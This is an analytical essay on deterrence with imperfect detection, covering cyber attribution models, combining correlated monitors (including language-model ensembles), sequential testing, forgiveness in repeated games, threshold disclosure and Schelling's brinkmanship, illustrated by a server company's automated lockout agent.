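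The defender also can't safely ignore the less aggressive attackers. If it blamed every attack on the most aggressive one, the others could attack without being punished. Baliga and colleagues use this to criticise the 2018 American cyber strategy, which focused on Russia and China. Neglecting other states would encourage them to attack, which would make Russia and China less suspect.

### Which improvements in detection help

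A better detector always helps an owner that has committed to a rule, but a defender that decides after each alarm has no such guarantee. Baliga and colleagues find that some improvements always reduce attacks in their model:

- Fewer false alarms. The remaining alarms are more convincing, so the defender retaliates more readily, and an attacker that behaves is less likely to suffer for it.
- Detecting more attacks by one attacker, if the new alarms would never lead to retaliation against anyone else.
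- Detecting more attacks in general, if detection works separately from identification. What the defender believes then depends only on the ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate, so catching more attacks has the same effect on its beliefs as cutting false alarms.
- Missing an attack altogether instead of detecting it without enough confidence to punish the attacker.

Surprisingly, detecting an attack can make it harder to punish other attackers. If the defender can't attribute the attack, it goes unpunished anyway, and it casts doubt on alarms that point to somebody else. For example, if American analysts couldn't tell teenage hackers from Iraq, detecting the teenagers made it harder to punish a real Iraqi attack.

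Detecting more attacks can backfire if the new ones are hard to attribute. In one example, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. It correctly identifies the rest of the Israeli attacks but mistakes another third of the Saudi attacks for Israeli ones. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%.

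Then Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi used to be certain to come from Saudi Arabia. Now the chance is only 38%, so Iran stops retaliating after such attacks, and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Some of those attacks look Israeli, so Iran's confidence that an apparently Israeli attack came from Israel drops from 76% to 62%, and it stops retaliating after those too. In the end, Israel and Saudi Arabia attack whenever they can and Iran never responds, although it now misses fewer attacks.

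Greater certainty can do harm even with a single attacker. In another example, the United States watches for attacks by North Korea. An alarm sounds after 75% of attacks and in 25% of rounds without an attack. North Korea gains 1/3 from attacking. The United States gains 1/2 from retaliating correctly and loses 1/2 from retaliating wrongly, so the United States is willing to retaliate only if the alarm is at least 50% likely to be real. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks in 25% of rounds and the United States retaliates after two thirds of alarms.

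Now American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and they can find it in a quarter of all attacks. When they find it, they are certain North Korea attacked. But an alarm without the code is less convincing than before, because a real attack might have contained it. The United States becomes less willing to retaliate after such alarms, and the certain cases are too few to deter North Korea on their own, so North Korea's attack rate rises from 25% to 33%.

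An ordinary alarm is exactly 50% likely to be real both before and after the discovery. If the chance were higher, the United States would always retaliate after such an alarm, and North Korea would stop attacking. If it were lower, the United States would never retaliate, and North Korea would always attack. The alarm's precision, meaning the chance that it is real, therefore depends on the defender's potential gains and losses, and the attack rate adjusts to keep it at that level. Measuring precision before and after the discovery would not show that deterrence had weakened.

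These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's detection is. If the defender could improve detection secretly, the attackers would not react and the defender could only gain. Baliga and colleagues think attackers would usually have at least some idea of how good it is.

### What a defender should commit to

In the North Korean example before the discovery, the United States retaliates after two thirds of alarms, which leaves North Korea indifferent between attacking and holding back. If the United States committed to retaliating after just over two thirds, North Korea would never attack. Every alarm would then be false, and the United States would retaliate wrongly in about one round in six, losing an average of about 1/12 a round. Without the commitment, the gains from right retaliation and the losses from wrong retaliation cancel out, but attacks cause an average loss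 of K/4 a round, which is at least 1/8 because K is at least 1/2 in the model. The commitment therefore leaves the United States better off, even though it lowers precision from 50% to zero.

The defender retaliates after almost the same share of alarms under both policies. But a defender without a commitment would stop retaliating as soon as the attacks stopped, and North Korea knows this.

More generally, Baliga and colleagues prove that the best commitment never makes any attacker attack more, and that for each attacker there is at least one signal after which the defender retaliates at least as often as before. But it shouldn't always retaliate more after every signal. In their example, there is one attacker, which has an opportunity half the time, and the alarm can be moderate or strong:

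| | Without commitment | With the best commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of opportunities used to attack | 100% | 50% |
| Retaliation after a moderate alarm | 50% | 0% |
| Retaliation after a strong alarm | 50% | 75% |
| Chance that a moderate alarm is real | 50% | 25% |
| Chance that a strong alarm is real | 75% | 50% |

The higher chance of retaliation after a strong alarm is enough to deter an attacker that has little to gain. A moderate alarm is just as likely without an attack as with one, so retaliating after it doesn't deter attacks. As attacks become rarer, a larger share of moderate alarms are false, so retaliating after them also does more harm than before. If two signals differ only in how strongly they implicate a particular attacker, the defender should increase retaliation after the stronger one first.

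This counts against some proposals for a tougher policy, such as Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's suggestion to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack that comes from their territory. A server's location is weak evidence of who used it, and the more attacks the policy deterred, the larger the share of remaining alarms that would be false.

The best targets for a stronger threat of retaliation are adversaries whose attacks are easy to attribute, or who would respond most to a small increase in the risk of punishment. These aren't necessarily the most aggressive adversaries, because a threat reduces attacks only by those who are close to changing their minds, much as in Kaplow's analysis of courts.

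In the model without commitment, giving the defender a more destructive weapon for retaliation never increases attacks. Adding a milder one can, because a defender that isn't sure whom to blame will be tempted to use it instead of the stronger weapon. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a defender may gain by ruling out the milder weapon in advance. They acknowledge that their model omits some dangers of threatening cyberattackers with nuclear weapons, such as making first use seem normal. The model also omits the possibility that a victim of mistaken retaliation will strike back.

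## Combining evidence, waiting and limiting the punishment

An owner can reduce both kinds of error at once by gathering better evidence, which may take more sensors or more time. An owner who can get neither can still limit the harm from a misfire.

### Two monitors instead of one

Suppose the server company adds a second monitor, which reads network traffic instead of usage logs. Its scores have the same averages and noise, and its errors are unrelated to errors in the logs. If the agent fires only when both scores are above 2, it catches 95.5% of overruns (0.977 × 0.977) and misfires on 0.05% of innocent nights (0.023 × 0.023). Misfires fall from eight a year to one in about five years, while the hit rate drops by only two percentage points.

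This rule still wastes information. It passes scores of 2.1 and 2.1, which are only about twice as likely with an overrun as without one, but rejects scores of 1.9 and 6, which are about six million times as likely with an overrun. The company does better to average the two scores, which leaves the means at 0 and 4 but divides the noise by √2, so the separation rises from 4 to about 5.7. The precision column again assumes one overrun in 10,000 nights.

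| Rule | Hit rate | Misfire rate | Precision | Average wait between misfires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score above 2 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.4% | 44 days |
| Both scores above 2 | 95.5% | 0.05% | 16% | 5 years |
| Average above 2.32 | 99% | 0.05% | 16% | 5 years |
| One score above 4 | 50% | 0.0032% | 61% | 86 years |
| Average above 2.83 | 95% | 0.0032% | 75% | 86 years |

With one monitor, the company had to miss half of all overruns to cut misfires to one every 86 years. With two monitors, it misses only 5% of them.

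### When the monitors make the same mistake

A common-cause error is a fault that misleads several sensors or checks at once, so their agreement proves little. Suppose both monitors use the same list of accounts to decide which job belongs to whom, and an outdated list causes one in ten of each monitor's misfires at a threshold of 2. Those errors hit both monitors on the same night. The rule that requires both scores to pass then misfires on about 0.27% of innocent nights, or once a year, instead of once in five years. Adding more monitors that use the same list would hardly help, because the outdated list alone would still cause a misfire about every 440 days.

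Shared errors can also be a matter of degree. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), which studies how to combine language models, writes the noise in each model's answer as

noise = √ρ × (part common to all) + √(1 − ρ) × (part of its own)

where ρ is the correlation between any two models' noise. If the monitors' scores follow this pattern, averaging n of them is worth as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, and that number never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.5, two monitors that misfire once in 86 years catch 73% of overruns instead of 95%. With ρ = 0.9 they catch 54%, barely more than one monitor does, and no number of extra monitors would raise that above 59%.

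The American "dead hand" proposal requires several algorithms of different design to agree before the system accepts an assessment, but such algorithms may be less independent than they seem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and the panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors in rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, 30 estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

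Models can even agree on the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

It is less clear how to choose models that err differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more alike among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, which suggests using models from different suppliers. But in the study of numerical estimates, models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also finds more shared errors among accurate models, which are the ones an owner would want to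 use. None of these tests involved detecting a provocation, so the exact correlations don't carry over to a retaliation trigger. The tests still show that an owner should measure how independent the models' errors are instead of inferring it from the number of suppliers.

Sensors that work on different physical principles are less likely to give false alarms at the same time, but a large enough meteoroid could still set off Perimeter's light, seismic and pressure sensors together.

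### Four states voting on retaliation

A group of governments could pool their judgements in the same way. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models a coalition of four states that jointly own a deterrent and vote on whether to use it. No such coalition exists today. American nuclear weapons in Europe, for example, remain under American control.

Each member votes to retaliate with probability p if there was an attack and q if there wasn't, so it acts as a noisy detector. p also reflects whether the member is willing to retaliate. The coalition adds up the weighted votes and retaliates if the total reaches a threshold. Aambø compares seven sets of weights. One treats all members equally and another lets a single member decide alone. The rest favour certain members, such as one with better technology or one that borders the adversary.

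He tries each set in fourteen environments, which differ in the members' values of p and q, and scores it by the area under its ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a real attack produces a higher weighted vote than a false alarm, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Equal weights had the highest average AUC at 0.932, followed by weights based on technology at 0.931, and a single decider had the lowest at 0.719.

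The figure for the single decider is too low because the calculation leaves out the part of the curve nearest the corner where the coalition never retaliates. Including that part raises the figure to about 0.785. The single decider still comes last, but it never does worse than guessing, contrary to Aambø's report that it did in one environment.

Equal weights did well mainly because they use four independent opinions. Unequal weights can do better if they match the members' real abilities. In an environment where p fell from 0.85 for the first member to 0.40 for the last, and q rose from 0.05 to 0.30, the weights that declined most steadily in that order did best. The same weights do badly if the coalition is wrong about who has the best information.

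To choose the number of votes required, Aambø uses Youden's J (H − F). Two votes out of four usually gave the highest J. He calls this majority rule, although by his own definition a majority would need three votes. For members with p = 0.85 and q = 0.05, and one attack in 10,000 checks, the results are:

| Votes required | Hit rate | Misfire rate | J | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 18.5% | 81% | 0.05% |
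| 2 | 98.8% | 1.4% | 97% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 89% | 0.048% | 89% | 16% |
| 4 | 52% | 0.0006% | 52% | 89% |

J does not depend on the base rate, and with two votes more than 99% of retaliations would strike a state that had not attacked. A coalition would probably vote only after something suspicious had happened, which would raise the base rate. But even if one vote in 100 concerned a real attack, only 42% of retaliations with two votes would strike a state that had attacked.

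Requiring all four votes misses almost half of all attacks, but it can still deter some adversaries. If retaliation would hurt an adversary three times as much as attacking would benefit it, a J of 33% is enough to deter it, and unanimity provides 52%. Misfires would also be more than 2,000 times as rare as under the two-vote rule. The drawback is that each member has a veto, so an adversary could prevent retaliation by frightening or bribing one member.

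All of this assumes that the votes are independent, which Aambø calls highly unlikely, since allies share intelligence. If a false report convinced all four members in one of every 10,000 checks, precision under the unanimity rule would fall from 89% to about 33%.

Aambø's condition for an attack also leaves out punishment without provocation. He assumes that the adversary gains B if it attacks and escapes retaliation, and loses C if the coalition retaliates. It therefore attacks if

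(1 − H) × B > H × C

Counting the F × C that it can expect to lose by keeping the peace, the adversary attacks if

(1 − H) × B > (H − F) × C

With Aambø's average values for two votes, an H of 0.92 and an F of 0.12, the coalition deters adversaries whose B is up to 11.5 times C under his condition, but only up to 10 times C once the condition includes wrongful retaliation. The gap is much wider when information is poor. When every member has p = 0.55 and q = 0.45, the limit falls from 3.1 times C under his condition to about 0.6 times C with wrongful retaliation included. Under his condition, a coalition that always retaliated, whether or not there was an attack, would also count as a perfect deterrent.

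### Waiting for more evidence

An owner with only one sensor can sometimes take more readings. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test, a way to decide when to stop. The owner multiplies the likelihood ratios of the readings as they arrive, and concludes that there was a provocation if the product rises above an upper limit, or that there was none if it falls below a lower limit. Between the limits, the owner takes another reading. For a hit rate of H and a misfire rate of F, the upper limit should be about H/F and the lower limit about (1 − H)/(1 − F).

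Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with error rates at least as low as this sequential test's needs fewer readings on average, whether or not there was a provocation (recounted in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, 2026). In *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) calculate how many readings the test saves compared with fixing the number in advance. When the two error rates are equal, the saving is between 36% and 75%. It is 51% for error rates of 5% and 58% for error rates of 1%.

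Suppose the server company can collect more evidence about a suspicious night, such as corrected bills or records from individual machines, but each item is weak, with a separation of only 1. It wants a hit rate of 97.7% and a misfire rate of 0.0032%. A test of fixed length would need 36 items. By Doerks and colleagues' formulas, Wald's test needs about 20 on average if the partner overran its cap, and fewer than 8 if it did not. The company clears the partner once the evidence is 44 times as likely without an overrun as with one, but locks it out only when the evidence is about 31,000 times as likely with an overrun. Clearing innocent partners sooner suits a trigger whose checks nearly all concern innocent behaviour. The real averages would be slightly higher, because the formulas assume that evidence accumulates continuously and stops exactly at the limit, whereas the last item usually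 overshoots it.

The test requires the errors in each reading to be independent. If someone recorded a job under the wrong account, 20 readings of the same log would all contain that mistake.

The owner must also be able to wait without much harm. The company can do so if the overrun has ended, because the partner gains nothing more in the meantime and a lockout next month hurts it about as much as one tomorrow. If the partner overran its cap every night while the company collected one reading a night, the partner would gain about $100,000 in 20 nights. A lockout that cost it $15,000 would not deter it, so the punishment would have to grow with the length of the provocation.

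For a nuclear state, the main question is whether its forces would survive an attack. If they would, it can wait to see whether missiles land, and explosions are much stronger evidence than a radar warning. Otherwise, it may have only minutes to decide, and no statistical method can create more readings in that time. Submarines that an enemy cannot find might therefore do more to prevent mistaken retaliation than a better detector.

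### Forgiving some provocations

If the partner also has a retaliation trigger, a wrongful lockout could set off a real one in return. Game theorists have studied this problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one common version, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player nothing.

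A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Two such players cooperate forever if neither makes a mistake. A single mistaken defection starts a feud in which they take turns defecting, and further mistakes can lead both to defect. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes that when mistakes occur, two tit-for-tat players earn no more in the long run than two players who choose at random. With the payoffs above, each earns 2.25 a round on average instead of 3.

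Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, discuss two remedies, generosity and contrition. A generous player retaliates against only two thirds of defections, so a mistake between two generous players leads to two further defections on average before they cooperate again. A contrite player who defects by mistake accepts punishment for one round without retaliating.

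Contrition works when a player makes the wrong move, because both players can see who was at fault. But it fails when a player misreads the other's move, as the company does when its detector misfires. The company thinks it has punished an overrun, while the partner knows that it kept the agreement and sees the lockout as unprovoked, so each waits for the other to show contrition. Generosity can still end the feud, because the players don't have to agree on who started it.

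But a player who forgives too often invites defection. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* derives a limit for players who take turns and remember only the last round. If cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, and each move goes wrong with probability ε, the limit can be written as

(chance of answering a defection) × (1 − 2ε) × b ≥ c

This has the same form as the condition for deterrence, with 1 − 2ε in place of H − F. When b is three times c, a player can forgive two thirds of defections if there are no errors, but only 44% if one move in five goes wrong. Errors make forgiveness more useful but reduce how much a player can safely forgive. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) likewise finds that noise makes forgiveness essential, but that others can exploit it when cooperation is not valuable enough.

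Forgiveness also helps when retaliation hits the wrong party. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) simulated players who each had several partners and sometimes reacted to one partner's behaviour by punishing another. In a grid of 24 tit-for-tat players and one who always defected, cooperation died out. When the 24 forgave a third of defections, the damage stayed close to the defector. More forgiveness would have slowed the spread further but also rewarded the defector.

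People seem to adapt to noise in a similar way. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 volunteers play the game. In most sessions, the computer had a one-in-eight chance of reversing each move, and players did not know when their partner's move had been reversed. Where the payoffs could support cooperation, players cooperated in 63% to 77% of the rounds right after their partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in games without errors. The successful strategies did not punish a first defection. In Rojas's experiment on price wars, by contrast, permanent punishment fitted the results best. Some players in the Fudenberg study also gave up on cooperation for good, but usually only after two or three defections.

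If a trigger produces a score, raising its threshold works better than ignoring alarms at random. At threshold 3, the server agent could ignore 60% of its alarms and still deter a partner that gains $5,000 from an overrun and loses $15,000 from a lockout, but it would misfire about once in five years. If it raised the threshold to 4.43 and acted on every alarm, it would deter the partner equally well and misfire once in 580 years, because the higher threshold would exclude the weakest alarms instead of a random selection.

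Waiting for a second alarm makes better use of the evidence. If the agent at threshold 3 fired only on a second alarm within 30 nights, it would misfire about once in 50 years. But the partner could then overrun its cap once a month with almost no risk of retaliation, which would cost the company $600,000 a year. This leniency suits provocations that do little harm unless the adversary repeats them.

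### Smaller punishments and corrections

A company could match the punishment to the strength of the evidence, with a one-day lockout for scores between 3 and 4.43 and a full month above that. A day's lockout costs the partner $500. The short lockouts would add about $250, or 5%, to the expected cost of an overrun. They would also raise an innocent partner's expected loss from $26 a year to about $270, because most misfires occur on weak evidence.

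Matching the punishment to the size of the provocation is easier to defend, because it gives a partner that has decided to cheat a reason to take less. Schelling's idea of breaking a large threat into smaller ones has a similar appeal.

The company can also correct mistakes after the trigger fires. Suppose an auditor investigates each lockout and ends the wrongful ones after three days. An innocent partner then loses $1,500 instead of $15,000, while a guilty one is still locked out for the full month. Even if the auditor wrongly released a quarter of guilty partners after three days, an overrun at threshold 3 would cost about $9,800 on average, well above the $5,000 it brings in.

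The company's own managers could not do this job credibly, because they would gain by ending every lockout. Myerson argues that the best judges of whether a state has kept its threats and promises are observers who are neither controlled by it nor hostile to it. An auditor chosen by both companies would qualify. This kind of correction works only if the owner can stop the punishment, so it would not help with a nuclear launch.

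### Whether to publish the threshold

The partner in the running example is deterred if it believes the threshold is no higher than 4.43. If the company keeps the threshold secret and the partner guesses 5, the partner will overrun its cap, even if the true threshold is 3. The company then suffers both the overruns and the lockouts.

Varying the threshold at random is no better. If the agent used 3 on half of all nights and 4.43 on the rest, it would catch 59% of overruns. A fixed threshold of 3.2 would catch 79% with the same misfire rate.

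Publishing the threshold has a different cost, because it helps the partner work out how much it can take. Suppose an overrun of half the usual size brings in $2,500 and raises the average score by 2 instead of 4. At a threshold of 4.43, the agent would catch less than 1% of these overruns. The partner would risk a loss of about $113 for a gain of $2,500, so it would take that much every night. To deter smaller overruns, the company has to lower the threshold:

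| Smallest overrun deterred | Highest threshold that works | Average wait between misfires |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | 4.43 | 580 years |
| Half size | 2.96 | 1.8 years |
| Quarter size | 2.32 | 98 days |
| Any size | 1.77 | 26 days |

Secrecy would not solve this problem for long, since the partner could start with a small overrun and increase it until the company reacted. Porter and colleagues describe the same trade-off in industrial control systems. A lower threshold reduces how far an attacker can disturb a machine without setting off an alarm, but it causes more false alarms.

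Accumulating evidence over time helps more. Porter and colleagues compare a detector that looks at each reading separately with CUSUM, which keeps a running total of how far readings exceed a set level, with a floor of zero. Small disturbances push the total over the threshold if they last long enough. If the server agent averaged its scores over a week of half-size overruns, the separation would be 5.3. The agent could then catch 90% of such weeks while misfiring on only 0.0032% of innocent ones. The partner would have gained $17,500 by the end of the week, so the company would need to extend the lockout from 30 days to about 40.

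An owner can publish the rule and still keep some of the detection method secret. This can be necessary because, as Porter and colleagues show, an attacker who knows a system well can feed it false measurements that look exactly like normal noise. Their solution, dynamic watermarking, adds a small random signal to the machine's controls and checks that the measurements respond to it. Only the control system knows the signal, so an attacker cannot reproduce the response. On a real robot following a path, this method detected attacks that three standard detectors missed. The server company could do something similar by running test jobs of known size at random times and checking that they appear in the logs. The partner would know the cap, the penalty and roughly how likely the agent was to catch a violation, but not which jobs were tests.

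## Whether accidental firing can serve as a threat

A misfire punishes an innocent party and gives the adversary less reason to behave. Yet in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling argues that the danger of an accident can work as a threat. He accepts that a state should normally keep the risk of accidental war as low as it can. But if that risk grows when the adversary misbehaves, it may frighten the adversary even though nobody would choose to carry out the punishment.

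In his argument, chance reduces a threat that would otherwise be too large and makes a punishment credible even though no sane leader would order it.

### Shrinking a threat with a lottery

Poker players randomise so that nobody can guess what they will do, but Schelling points out that a threatener usually wants the adversary to predict its response correctly. Randomising instead helps a threatener make a smaller threat when the punishment itself can't be reduced. Someone who has a grenade but would have preferred tear gas can threaten a small chance that the grenade goes off.

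The size of a threat matters to its maker when the threat might fail. In Schelling's example, the adversary gets 0 if it complies, 1 if it defies the threat and escapes punishment, and −X if the threatener punishes it. The threatener gets 1, 0 and −Y in the same three cases. It commits itself to punishing defiance with probability q. Complying is then at least as good as defying when

q ≥ 1 / (1 + X)

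The partner in the running example gains $5,000 from an overrun and ends up $10,000 worse off if a lockout follows. X is therefore 2, and q must be at least one third, as before. If the loss were 99 times the gain, a 1% chance of lockout would be enough.

Now suppose that Y is also 99 and there is a 5% chance that the adversary will defy the threat whatever its size, perhaps because the message never arrived. If punishment is certain, the threatener can expect 0.95 − (0.05 × 99), or −4, and would do better to make no threat. If the chance of punishment is 1%, the threatener can expect about 0.9.

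This assumes that the chance of failure doesn't depend on q. Schelling compares it to a world with two kinds of burglars: those who steal for money and give up when the risk is high enough, and those who steal for fun and ignore any punishment. If burglars instead differ by degrees in how easily they are deterred, a higher q deters more of them, and the smallest q that works on a typical burglar may be too small.

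A lottery adds little if the owner can adjust the punishment itself. Schelling shows that, in his example, a 50% chance of the full punishment is equivalent to a certain punishment half as large. A retaliation trigger doesn't need a lottery either, because its detector already misses some provocations, which scales the threat down. Misfires don't scale it down, because they happen on nights without an overrun.

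### Threats that go off by mistake

A gun pointed at a burglar may fire before he can surrender, and a watchdog may bite people who never trespassed. Schelling also imagines a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe the threat until the car speeds up, so the driver can make it only by starting to carry it out.

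Suppose that the chance of accidental punishment is a fixed fraction, a, of the chance of punishment for defiance. A fiercer dog, for example, bites more trespassers and also more passers-by. If the adversary complies, the threatener still loses Y whenever an accident happens, so the threat is worth making only if

q < 1 / [a(1 + Y)]

With Y at 99 and a at 10%, q must be below 10%. Schelling keeps the lower limit at 1/(1 + X), which is 1% when X is 99.

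His lower limit is right for the driver. The most dangerous seconds come before the hitchhiker can react, and he runs that risk whatever he then decides. But it is too low for the dog, which goes on biting people who keep off the property. Keeping off is then less attractive, and the lower limit becomes

q ≥ 1 / [1 + (1 − a)X]

When a is 10%, the correction is small, raising the minimum q from 1% to 1.1%. When a is 90%, the dog bites passers-by almost as readily as trespassers, and q would have to be at least 9.2% to keep trespassers out but below 1.1% for the dog to be worth keeping. No q meets both conditions, although Schelling's limits would still allow one between 1% and 1.1%. The same correction puts H − F, rather than H alone, into the condition for deterrence.

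### A risk that nobody fully controls

A threatener normally has to say that it will act. If it says only that it may, it admits that it can still choose not to, and the adversary can guess that the threatener will not choose to hurt itself. Schelling finds an exception when the outcome does not depend entirely on the threatener's choice.

His main example is inadvertent war. When the Soviet Union put pressure on another country, tension rose and both sides put their nuclear forces on alert. Forces on alert are more likely to react to a false alarm or a misunderstanding. Soviet leaders might therefore have feared that a small advance would lead to nuclear war, even if they were sure that the United States would never start one over it. This fear did not require the United States to prefer war or to have committed itself to fighting.

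Brinkmanship is the deliberate use of such a risk. Schelling describes the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm, with two people roped together on it. Neither can credibly threaten to jump. But either can move further down to where they might both slip, and nobody knows exactly how much each step adds to the danger.

He sees limited wars the same way. He compares the American troops in Europe to a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism that becomes more likely to go off as the enemy advances. Even a local war the West expected to lose could deter an attack, because any fighting would raise the chance of a much larger war.

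Threatening a chance of retaliation has some practical advantages over promising certain retaliation. If the enemy cannot stop, for instance because it has lost control of its allies, a state that promised all-out war must start one or lose its credibility, but a state that threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war will probably survive. The threat also keeps its force if the enemy goes ahead and nothing happens, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette gives a person no reason to think the next round is safer.

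However, the risk has to be real. Schelling remarks that a government cannot just announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control. He is also sceptical of keeping the enemy guessing about whether the government will choose to retaliate, because the enemy may guess correctly that it will not.

### Which risks give leverage

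An adversary can face punishment that may or may not follow a provocation, a shared danger that lasts only while the adversary holds out, or misfires that are equally likely whatever it does. In the table, the punishment has a one-in-three chance of following a provocation, and the other two dangers come from a trigger with a 1% chance of misfiring on each day of a ten-day crisis.

| Kind of risk | Risk if the adversary behaves or yields | Risk if it provokes or holds out | Difference |
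|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain punishment after a provocation | 0% | 33% | 33 points |
| Shared danger that ends when it yields (here, after one day) | 1% | 9.6% | 8.6 points |
| Misfires unaffected by its behaviour | 9.6% | 9.6% | 0 |

The risk of accidental firing gives an adversary a reason to change its behavior only if that behavior affects the risk. A trigger that misfires very easily and stays armed in peacetime provides no such reason. If the trigger had a 1% chance of misfiring each day, even an adversary that behaved perfectly would face a 97% chance of a misfire within a year.

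If a trigger's owner switches it on only in a crisis, as Soviet leaders were supposed to do with Perimeter, the risk of a misfire can serve as a threat because an adversary can avoid it by not starting a crisis. But this works only if the adversary controls whether there is a crisis. If a third country or the owner causes one, the adversary faces the risk despite having done nothing to bring it on.

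Richard Nixon's attempt to look dangerously unstable, which Pauly and McDermott discuss in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), shows how a threat can fail on this point. Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe that he might do anything to end the war. In October 1969 he supported that impression by sending eighteen B-52 bombers with thermonuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace, where they turned and circled. The danger was partly real, since two of the bombers flew so close to each other that an air force report later called the operation unsafe.

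The North Vietnamese were not impressed. A senior diplomat recalled that they saw American troops withdrawing and concluded that Nixon's stick was getting smaller. Pauly and McDermott add that the strategy might have failed even if it had convinced them. Someone who believes an opponent is truly mad has no reason to give in, because a madman may not stop when he gets what he asked for.

### Ten days of brinkmanship

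Suppose an adversary occupies disputed territory, and a state responds by arming a trigger that fires if it detects a missile attack. The adversary has no plan to launch missiles, so any firing during the crisis would be a mistake. With the running example's detector and a threshold of 2.33, the chance of a mistaken firing would be 1% a day.

If the adversary holds out for ten days, the chance of at least one misfire is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. It rises to 26% after 30 days and about 50% after 69. If the adversary withdraws after a day and the state disarms the trigger, both sides will have run only a 1% risk.

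In this example, the adversary keeps the territory permanently if it holds out for ten days. If a nuclear disaster would hurt the adversary at least 10.6 times as much as the territory would benefit it, the adversary does better to withdraw after the first day, provided the state then disarms the trigger. If the state would leave the trigger armed for all ten days anyway, the adversary has no reason to withdraw, however terrible the disaster, because it runs the same 9.6% risk either way.

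According to Schelling, a threat of this kind must carry a risk large enough to make resistance unprofitable, but small enough for the adversary to believe that the threatener would be willing to create it. Suppose that a disaster is 20 times as bad for each side as winning the territory is good. The daily risk must then be at least 0.54% to persuade the adversary to withdraw after one day. The threatening state also bears the risk for that day, which is worthwhile only if the risk is below 4.8%. The state should choose a risk near the bottom of this range, since a higher one puts it in more danger without changing the adversary's decision.

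The range disappears if withdrawal is slow. If the adversary needs nine of the ten days to remove its troops, withdrawing spares it only one day of danger. The daily risk would have to be about 4.8% to make withdrawing worthwhile, and the state would then face a 36% chance of disaster before the withdrawal was complete. Schelling argues that when a threat starts being carried out immediately, compliance must be quick. Ordinary deterrence does not require this, because the threat is carried out only if the adversary acts.

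The example also assumes that the state will keep the trigger armed for ten days. The state is in as much danger as the adversary, so the adversary may wait for the state to give up first. At a daily risk of 1% and a loss of 20 times the prize, the adversary's expected loss from waiting one more day is about a fifth of the prize. If it thinks there is more than a 20% chance each day that the state will give up, it should wait. The number of days already survived doesn't affect this choice, because the risk is the same each day.

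Schelling's ideal solution is a small black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and both sides know the probability that a spin will start a war. The owner demonstrates that nobody can stop the box until the adversary meets the owner's demands. In a footnote, Schelling suggests that a more automatic device may be less dangerous, because the adversary has less reason to prolong the crisis to test the owner's nerve.

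But the box needs a second detector to tell when the adversary has complied, and that detector will make errors too. If it missed a completed withdrawal half the time, the danger would last an extra day on average. If it instead wrongly registered a withdrawal on one day in ten, an adversary that never withdrew would face a total risk of only 9.2%, however long it held out, because the box would probably switch itself off before it fired. The owner could check for compliance instead, but it could then end the crisis whenever it lost its resolve, which would again give the adversary a reason to wait.

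A detector's misfires are also a poor substitute for the roulette wheel because the adversary has to know roughly how large the danger is, and even the owner may not know how often its detector would misfire in a crisis. Unfamiliar military movements could make the misfire rate much higher than in peacetime tests.

### How much risk each side will accept

Powell (2009), in *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship*, considers how a state might still use the threat of a massive nuclear attack when the other side could destroy it in return. Following Schelling, he answers that the state would take steps that raised the risk of such an attack, rather than threaten to launch one deliberately.

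Pauly and McDermott describe the usual prediction of theories of this kind. The side that cares more about the dispute will tolerate more risk, and the other concedes when the danger becomes too great for it. For a side that can win by holding out, the largest total risk worth running is

prize / (prize + loss from disaster)

where both are measured against the result of yielding. With a loss of 20 times the prize, this is about 4.8%. With a loss of 9 times the prize, it is 10%.

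Anything that makes a disaster less harmful to one side lets that side run greater risks. Powell (2003) finds that American missile defences would give the United States a little more freedom of action and make a hostile state with a few missiles more likely to back down in a crisis. Unless the defences were extremely effective, however, they would probably also raise the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States, and even the risk of nuclear weapons landing there. A country that judges itself safer, even correctly, presses its demands harder, which makes its crises more dangerous.

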